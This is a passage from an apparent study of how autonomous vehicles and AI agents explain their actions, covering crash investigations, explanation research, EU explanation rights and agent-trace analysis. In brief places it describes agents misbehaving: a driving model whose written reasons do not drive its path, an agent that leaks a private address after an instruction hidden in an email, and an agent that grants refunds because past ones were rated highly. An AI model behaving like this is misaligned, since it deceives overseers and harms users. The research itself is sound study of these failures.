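The investigators could build the timeline because the software had stored its intermediate results as well as its commands. Uber gave them the classifications, predicted paths and plans, and replayed the sensor data for them. The Volvo's own recorders confirmed the speed and other movements, but stored only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The car's emergency braking system was off, so its module had recorded nothing about it.

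The video from the car's forward-facing cameras would have been misleading by itself, because the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that no driver could have avoided her. When the police drove the car slowly towards the site at night a few days later, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

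The operator's explanation of her own behaviour also conflicted with the records. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for five of the last six seconds, and records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. None of this evidence came from the driving software, so even a complete log of its decisions would have left out an important part of the explanation.

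### The operator and the company

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it rarely fails. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

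Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention unusually important. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Supervisors could have checked on operators through the inward-facing cameras, but they rarely watched the videos. The unit had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for safety. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber trained operators to expect people to cross mid-block, but the software was not designed to account for this.

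People readily choose causes like the operator's use of her phone, because it was deliberate and broke a rule. The NTSB's analysis suggests that the company's part was at least as important. According to the NTSB, people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they become more complacent as the automation improves. A company that relies on one person to monitor automation for hours should expect lapses.

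The car could have reported that a rule prevented it from braking, and perhaps that the rule existed to avoid false alarms. However well its designers had equipped it to answer questions, it could not have explained why nobody had provided an adequate substitute for the missing braking. Investigators had to interview people and read company documents to find that out.

### Telling the driver what, why or both

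Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what a car should say to its driver roughly one second before it brakes by itself. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a person stepping into the road. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead" and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard no message.

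Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged people to leave the driving to the car, even though the car did not steer. People who heard a reason rated the car more highly on a scale that included "helpful" and "reliable". The group that heard both the action and the reason drove most safely but felt least positive about the drive, while people who heard only the reason felt most positive. Koo and colleagues think the combined message may have been too much to process while driving.

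They claim in their summary that reasons led to better driving, which is stronger than their results support. For drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference to how often they left the road. Leaving the road was also the only one of six driving measures to show a significant effect, so chance is harder to rule out than its p-value of about 0.01 suggests.

The message "Obstacle ahead" is also as much a warning about the road as an explanation of the car's behaviour. A driver can use it to look for the obstacle without learning how the car makes decisions. A car can give this warning only after it has detected the hazard. In Tempe, the warning would have come too late, because the software did not register an obstacle fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

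### Timing, detail and mistakes

Passengers in a fully automated car can do less with an explanation, so researchers have mostly measured how it makes them feel. DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* describes research at the University of Michigan. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that explanations increased trust only if they came before the action. If an accident blocks the road ahead, for example, the car would announce its detour before taking it instead of explaining it afterwards.

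That is a reasonable way to spare a passenger an unpleasant surprise, but greater trust could be dangerous in a supervising driver. The Tempe operator probably trusted the car too much already, and the NTSB has also found overreliance on automation in two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

More detailed explanations can also make passengers more anxious. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Daniel Omeiza and colleagues had 39 people ride in a driving simulator and hear either specific or vague explanations. People felt safer with specific explanations when the car perceived its surroundings almost without error, but became more anxious when the explanations revealed its mistakes. This is a problem for a company that wants calm passengers, but the anxiety may be justified, as it would have been for anyone who watched the Uber car's display change from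 "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle".

An automated car can also give wrong explanations while driving correctly. Robert Kaufman and his colleagues tested how such errors affect passengers in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with its explanations. People also rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. They evidently treated a bad explanation as a sign of bad driving, which is sensible if the same process produces both, but a mistake if a separate program writes the explanations. Because participants could notice the errors, the study does not show what happens when an explanation is false but fits everything the passenger can see, like the hospital robot's message about the crowded corridor.

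Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) reviewed this research in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. Their priorities for future work include knowing who is asking, explaining at the right time and using terms people can follow. The content of the explanation also has to be correct, which is harder to check with newer driving software.

### Spoken reasons and steering

Investigators could construct the Tempe timeline because Uber's software worked in stages and produced a named result at each one. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into a path or steering commands. It may never produce a classification such as "bicycle" for a recorder to store, so investigators would face the same difficulties as researchers trying to explain game-playing networks.

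Some developers have added language to such systems. The model generates a description of the scene and a reason in words before it predicts the car's path. A passenger can hear the reason and an investigator can read it later, but the model could output "slowing for the cyclist" and base the car's speed on something else.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the written reasoning of driving models affected the paths they planned. The researchers trained models on examples with and without reasoning, and also removed other information, such as the car's recent movement and its route. Removing the reasoning hardly affected the quality of the planned paths, while removing the other information made them much worse. The reasoning therefore seems to have been largely a by-product in these models. They were research models scored on recorded drives, so the result may not apply to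 commercial cars. It does show that a sensible commentary is not enough to establish what steered the car.

Nvidia's researchers addressed the problem when training Alpamayo-R1, a driving model they described in 2025, by rewarding agreement between its written reasons and its planned path. That should reduce obvious contradictions, such as a car that announces a stop and keeps going. But agreement does not prove that the reason produced the path. To test that, researchers would have to remove the stated cause, here the cyclist, and see whether the path changes, as with the hospital robot.

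### What the rules require cars to record

Vehicle rules have concentrated on recording simpler facts. UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and whether people were wearing seat belts. UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, also requires a log of when the system starts or stops driving, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision.

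The second kind of record mainly helps to show whether the person or the system was driving. If the Uber car had kept only these two records, investigators would have known that the automation was on until the last moment, that the car slowed slightly and that the operator braked after the impact, but nothing about the changing classifications. Regulation No. 157 also requires times to be accurate only to within a second, whereas the Uber software changed its classification several times in about a second.

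IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, defines transparency separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, with levels from 0 to 5 for each group. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the person can also ask what it would do in a given situation. A designer can therefore choose a high level for investigators and a lower one for passengers, which fits the different needs at each SAE automation level better than a single requirement to be "explainable" would.

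Even a more detailed recorder stores only what its designers thought to record. It can't show a reason that the software never represented, or why a company chose its braking limit. In a driverless car, someone hundreds of miles away may also make part of the decision.

### Robotaxis and school buses

At 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped to collect children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning it is designed to drive without supervision from anyone in the car. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car then passed the bus.

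The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five non-Waymo vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

This briefly explains why the car moved off, but it leaves open why the agent said no, why the software needed the agent's answer, and whether the software had evidence of its own that should have outweighed that answer. The agent may have had a poor image, misread a good one or answered too quickly. To settle these points, investigators would need to know what the agent saw and what the software detected, as well as the message and the reply. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report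 to take one to two years.

The incident was one of many. A media report about a car in Atlanta had prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to open its own investigation in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, using cameras on its buses. Without Waymo's logs, outsiders could therefore show what the cars had done, but not why they had done it.

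Waymo described the fault in December 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In certain circumstances, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. By the time of the report, Waymo had updated the software in all the affected cars, just over 3,000 of them.

The violations continued after the update, so either that account was incomplete or the repair was faulty. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The January incident suggests one possible gap, since a change to the driving software may not help if a person tells the car that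 the bus's signals are off.

The choice of comparison matters in these cases too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This explains why the car didn't stop in time by comparing it with a person driving at the same speed. A parent might instead compare it with a driver who had slowed down earlier because children were arriving at school. Waymo's calculation doesn't cover this, but NHTSA's investigation may, because it includes how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those times.

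## The legal right to an explanation

A customer whose application is rejected by a computer lacks the power that vehicle regulators have to demand a car's records from its manufacturer. In the European Union, she relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Anjomshoae and colleagues thought the regulation might partly explain the growth of research on explainable agents. The GDPR entitles some people to an explanation, but only of certain automated decisions about them, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether it granted even that right.

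### Decisions without human involvement

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the regulation's purpose, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

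A company may still automate these decisions if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 15 lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

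The right therefore seems to depend on autonomy in an all-or-nothing way. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed considering separately, only deciding matters here. If a bank automated the collection and analysis of a customer's data but left the decision to an employee, it apparently would not have to explain the program's logic to the customer.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

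Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out, for instance, whether belonging to a minority made the model less likely to recommend a loan.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right exists in the GDPR. They pointed out that only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals are not binding. The safeguards listed in Article 22, which is binding, do not include an explanation.

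Wachter and her co-authors also argued that "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant only a general description of how the system works. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide this information around the time they obtain the data, usually before they have made any decision they could explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so the researchers gave them the same meaning there. On this reading, a bank would have to tell a customer that it scores applicants on income and payment history, but not why it had rejected her.

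Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it lets a person exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A customer can hardly contest a refusal if she knows only which factors the bank considers in general. The EU's highest court later made much the same argument.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman in Austria identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes her attempts to find out why.

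The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her it had assigned "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

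The ruling was final, but the company provided nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

A customer learns very little from being told that her age, sex and address were weighted equally. She still doesn't know how the company turned each of them into a number or which one lowered her score.

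The company disclosed a score indicating that CK had very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of that score would therefore not have explained the refusal. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Wachter and her co-authors were correct that Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, and it cited recital 71 to support its interpretation of Article 15.

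The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the refusal was based on a different assessment from the one the company had disclosed, the company had to explain how it had produced the undisclosed one.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the company must explain even a complicated process. The requirement to be concise fits Miller's view that a complete list of causes is rarely a good explanation, and it would rule out answering a customer's question with an agent's entire log.

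The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed explanations of this kind with Chris Russell after the earlier dispute. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have agreed if she had earned £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to change, and the bank doesn't have to publish its model.

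Such a comparison can still leave out what matters most. Suppose a company requires 60 points and gives an applicant 50. She would have earned 10 more if she had lived at her address for another two years, and 12 more if she had lived in the next postcode. If the company mentions only the first comparison, she may wait two years, whereas the second may lead her to object that it is penalising her for her neighbourhood. The company has to tell her that it used her postcode, but the Court did not explain how to choose between several true comparisons.

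### Checking the explanation

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended much fuller disclosure. The expert thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the company's account of its method matched its results.

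The Court did not adopt this list as a minimum. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but she may not receive enough information to verify it herself. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by how convincing it seems.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

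This arrangement protects customers from a company that simply declares its method secret, but it can be slow. The Court gave its judgment more than five years after the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour. The Court interprets EU law in such cases and leaves the national court to settle the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### When a score counts as the decision

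CK's case had been on hold until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. That judgment dealt with a score that an agency calculates automatically and a bank then uses when deciding whether to lend.

According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer was refused credit because of her SCHUFA score and asked the agency how it had calculated the score. The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA argued it made no decision about her, since the lender decided independently what to do with the score.

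The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if the score did not count as a decision, the customer would lose her right to have the agency explain it.

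Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender. This is sensible, because the bank employee may know only the number.

The judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever a program proposes, because the law's application depends on how much the score influences the decision in practice. People may accept a program's recommendation even when it is wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, so having a person involved is weak evidence of independent judgement.

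But "draws strongly" is a matter of degree. A lender that refuses 98 per cent of low-scoring applicants clearly relies on the score, while one that refuses 60 per cent after considering other information might not. The judgment sets no percentage, and a customer is unlikely to know the lender's figures.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal would have made clear that a company can automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It was separate from the AI regulation adopted in July 2026, which left Article 22 unchanged.

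### Decisions that people make with AI

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by covering decisions that a person plays a real part in making. Under Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), people can demand an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

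Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A bank employee who weighed a credit score against other evidence could thus owe the customer an explanation under Article 86 even if the GDPR did not require one. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in a commentary that the article's practical effect may be limited because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

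BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reasoning about CK should also apply to Article 86, since both laws require explanations to be "meaningful". BEUC wants explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it.

The wording of Article 86 does not clearly support BEUC's reading. A bank might try to satisfy the article by telling a customer that the system rated her a high risk and that an employee gave this rating more weight than her income. That would explain the system's role and perhaps the main elements of the decision, but not why the system gave her that rating. BEUC's reading would make the right more useful, and BEUC recommends official guidelines to settle such questions.

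### The date of Article 86

It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had told consumers that the right would apply from then. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III.

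The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so read literally, the article already applies. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A company could plausibly argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can demand an explanation. A customer could also plausibly reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, according to the final text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private lender that kept an old scoring program unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 for years.

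### Robots and extended activity

Most people who have needed explanations from robots would get little help from either law. The Atacama scientists wanted to know why the rover had not taken more images, but the rover had made no decision about the scientists themselves. The nurse has no legal right to know why the hospital robot chose a corridor. Langley's commander is responsible for the robot's mission, but the robot does not affect her legal position when it changes its goal.

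Article 86 excludes many machines even when they can hurt people. It leaves out the part of Annex III on critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic. It also excludes AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components of products. For machinery, the Omnibus also moved most of the requirements into separate product rules. Vehicle regulations instead require records of particular events, mainly for investigators.

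This division of labour is reasonable because a customer contesting a refusal and an engineer investigating a crash need different explanations. But researchers therefore cannot cite the GDPR as a general requirement for autonomous agents to explain their behaviour.

### An agent that cancels a booking

Software agents that deal with customers fall partly within these laws. Suppose a woman rents a flat for the first month of a new job, and the rental company's software agent cancels the booking the night before she is due to arrive. Over the previous two days, the agent has checked her payment, obtained her fraud score and exchanged messages with the flat's owner. The company cancels bookings with a score above 80. Hers is 84, including eight points added because her card is registered at a different address from the one she gave.

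She must first show that the cancellation affected her significantly. She would have a stronger case if she lost a place to live just before starting a job than if she lost a weekend away and got a full refund. CK's case offers little guidance, because the Court did not discuss whether losing a €10 phone contract was significant enough.

If the cancellation qualifies, she could demand the following:

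- The company must give her a copy of the personal data it used, including the fraud score.
- It must explain in plain language how the agent used these data to reach its decision. It could tell her about the limit of 80 and add that, if the addresses had matched, her score would have been 76 and the booking would have stood.
- If it relied on the contract to justify automating the decision, it must let her put her case to a person who can reconsider it.

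She could not insist on the agent's full log or code. The company normally has a month to answer, so the explanation might arrive after her stay would have ended.

Her rights would change if an employee took part:

| Who decides to cancel | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Yes, if the effect is significant | Unlikely |
| An employee who almost always accepts the agent's proposal | Probably, by analogy with the SCHUFA judgment | Unlikely |
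| An employee who weighs the proposal against other evidence | Probably not, though she can still ask for her data | Unlikely |

Article 86 would probably not help because Annex III does not list holiday or rental bookings. The annex does cover credit scoring, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

Now suppose her fraud score was low and the agent cancelled because it misread a message from the owner about a broken boiler. She would want to know this just as much. But the right the Court described concerns how the company used her personal data, and the agent may have used only her name and booking number to cancel the booking. The company could explain that use accurately without mentioning the boiler. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare the owner's message with the agent's record of what it did next.

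## Language-model agents explained from their execution records

The rental agent's misreading of the owner's message would show up in its execution trace, the log of what an agent received, wrote and did at each step. A language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, cannot look up a payment or cancel a booking by itself. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs that it calls by writing a request in a fixed format. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes the loop in which the resulting agent works:

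1. The model receives the user's goal and the record so far.
2. It writes an action, such as a request for a guest's payment details, often after some reasoning.
3. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the record.
4. The model receives the longer record and chooses again, until it gives a final answer.

In symbols, the agent chooses its next action like this:

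a<sub>t+1</sub> ~ π( · | g, τ<sub>≤t</sub>)

Here g is the goal, τ<sub>≤t</sub> is the trace up to step t, and π is the agent's policy. The sign ~ means the agent samples its action from a probability distribution, so it may act differently if an investigator reruns it from the same point.

According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a trace can include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, changes to the agent's memory and messages between agents. Such a trace is close to the episodic memory Langley and colleagues wanted agents to have, but it may omit the alternatives the language model rejected.

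### Why scoring the inputs is not enough

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs. For single predictions they used LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. They applied these methods to models that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. The word "software" pushed the prediction towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away. When they altered the advertisements slightly, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network.

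A run of fifty steps is harder to explain in this way. Suppose the rental agent read at step 12 that the boiler would be mended by Friday, but noted that the flat had no heating, and cancelled the booking at step 50. Scoring the inputs at step 50 might highlight "no heating" in the agent's own note. This would correctly identify what influenced the last action, but the mistake happened 38 steps earlier. An investigator could also score the inputs at step 12, but she would first have to know to examine that step.

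Chaduvula and colleagues therefore examined the traces of agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 tasks of finding information on the web. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being given the outcome and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as keeping consistent track of the situation and choosing suitable tools. On the airline tasks, agents that lost track of the situation succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, and the others 73.5 per cent. On the web tasks, every agent that chose an unsuitable tool failed, but this means little because only two of the 33 runs succeeded.

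The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success on the airline tasks from the six marks, and used SHAP to explain its predictions. The SHAP scores showed which rules mattered most across all the runs, but only the marks on each trace showed which rule the agent had broken in that run.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP to a summary of each run, not to the agent's model at any step, so they did not test how much it could reveal about the model at individual steps. The marks also depend on GPT-5's judgement, and breaking a rule did not always do harm, since agents marked down for using tools incorrectly succeeded more often than the rest. The percentages above imply that 31 airline runs succeeded, but the paper gives 28 elsewhere. The case for explaining whole runs rests more on examples like the boiler than on these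 numbers.

### From a trace to a report

A trace can be too long for a customer or manager to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a program that turns one into a short account in ordinary language. They could have given the trace to a language model and asked for a summary, but they put several steps in between:

1. The program converts the trace into a standard sequence, which separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
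2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. For each step, the model proposes whether the agent now acts as if each requirement is met, judging by what the agent does next. It also looks for evidence that the requirement is met. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own notes and requests, and external evidence from the results its tools returned. The model must point to the place in the trace that supports each proposal.
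4. Ordinary code discards proposals that point to the wrong kind of entry or to nothing at all. It then labels each requirement using a fixed table.
5. A language model writes the account from the resulting report, without using the original trace.

The table covers all eight combinations of behaviour and evidence:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
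|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. In the other four, it either acts without evidence or fails to act on evidence it has.

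Suppose someone asks an agent who designed the town library and when it opened. There are two requirements, the architect's name and the year:

| Step | Observation | Next action | Architect | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A web page names Maria Holm as the architect | Searches for the architect again | Missed external evidence | Genuine gap |
| 2 | Another page also names Holm | Opens the library's website to find the year | Externally grounded | Genuine gap |
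| 3 | The website fails to load | Answers "Maria Holm, 1962" | Externally grounded | Ungrounded |

The account might then read: "The agent found the architect's name and confirmed it with a second search. It could not open the library's website, and nothing in its record supports the year 1962." The year could still be right, because the model may have learned it during training, but the warning would be useful even then. Vineis and colleagues do not try to judge whether the answer is correct.

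However, these labels can treat a guess as evidence just because the agent wrote it down. If the agent had written "I recall that the library opened in 1962" before answering, the year could be labelled self grounded, which the table treats as a match between behaviour and evidence. A reader who saw the label could still tell that only the agent's own words supported the date, so the account should make that clear.

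### How accurate the reports were

Vineis and colleagues tested the program on 548 traces from agents answering questions. Two of the agents were their own: a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and a plan-and-act agent, which plans, acts and then reflects on the result. The remaining traces came from TRAIL, a published collection that mainly records agents' internal reasoning and does not explicitly show their tool calls.

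For 32 of the traces, a human annotator filled in the same kind of report by hand. The researchers then calculated how much of it the program had reproduced:

fidelity = requirements reported correctly, added up over all steps ÷ requirements in the human report, added up over all steps

The library example has two requirements and three steps, so it has six entries. One wrong entry would give a score of 5/6, or 0.83. An entry counted as wrong if any part of it, including the supporting evidence, differed from the human version.

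For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the trace, the list of requirements and the report format, and asked it to complete the whole report in one step.

| Agent | Traces | Fidelity of the program | Fidelity of direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.90 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.84 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.64 | 0.046 |

About three-quarters of the directly prompted reports scored zero. The program did worst on the TRAIL traces, although all eight had ten steps or fewer, perhaps because they contained less information about what the agent's tools had returned. Eight traces are too few to be sure.

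The human evaluators also judged the finished accounts, rating 97 per cent of the program's positively overall, compared with 31 per cent of those that the language model wrote straight from the trace. Most of the direct accounts seemed reasonably complete, but 46 per cent received the lowest rating for faithfulness to the trace. The researchers also gave the directly prompted reports to the program's narrator. Its accounts mostly matched those reports, but the reports were poor, and fewer than half of the accounts covered everything essential.

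Of the 23 direct accounts that both a language-model judge and a person assessed, the model rated 83 per cent as good overall and the person 22 per cent. The judge did much better when it compared accounts with the program's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 that a person had found unfaithful. A company that relied on a language model to check its agents' explanations would therefore benefit from giving it something specific to check them against.

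Direct prompting scored only 0.06 overall for fidelity, but the measure is strict and based on a format that Vineis and colleagues designed themselves. A model could understand what the agent did and still score zero because it filled in the entries incorrectly, so the score does not mean that it gets 94 per cent of a run wrong. The ratings of the finished accounts are a fairer comparison, and they still show a large difference.

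Direct prompting also failed to produce any account for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each, while the program always produced one. Vineis and colleagues explain that some traces were too long for their free Gemini plan to process at once. A model that could process more text might have succeeded on these. But length cannot fully explain the failures, because direct prompting failed more often on TRAIL's traces than on the longer ones from the plan-and-act agent.

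All the tasks involved answering questions, and the requirements for such tasks are fairly easy to list in advance. Listing them would be harder for an agent that negotiates with a landlord over two days. Vineis and colleagues measured how well the accounts described the traces, but not whether they helped anyone find a mistake or predict what the agent would do next.

Finally, an account can be faithful to the trace without giving the cause of an action. The library agent read Holm's name on a page before giving it in its answer, but the trace alone doesn't prove that it would have answered differently without that page.

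### Finding the step that led to an action

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find such causes by measuring the model's probabilities. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately gives her a refund. No error message appears and the customer may be pleased, so a search for failures would find nothing. But the agent had retrieved a memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings.

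Their method first replays the record one item at a time and measures how likely the model is to take the action it eventually took:

gain from item i = log P(action | items 1 to i) – log P(action | items 1 to i – 1)

Suppose the probability of a refund is 2 per cent after the customer's question, 40 per cent once the memory is added and 44 per cent after the next item. The memory's gain is log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, while the next item's gain is only about 0.1, so the method selects the memory.

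It then scores each sentence in the selected item by adding two numbers. The first is how far the log probability of the action falls when the sentence is removed. The second is the log probability of the action given that sentence alone, minus its log probability given the full record up to that point. If removing the sentence about high ratings reduces the probability from 40 to 5 per cent, the first number is about 2.1. If the sentence alone gives a probability of 20 per cent, the second is about –0.7, for a total of 1.4.

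Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had designed to have recognisable causes. In one, an agent acting as a financial adviser recommended a $1,000 office chair, although it had been told to be extremely frugal. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user had ignored the agent's advice, bought an expensive laptop and earned $800 with it. In another run, an agent leaked a private address, and the method traced the leak to an instruction hidden in an email.

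Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was among them 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two existing methods. These figures match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference is small.

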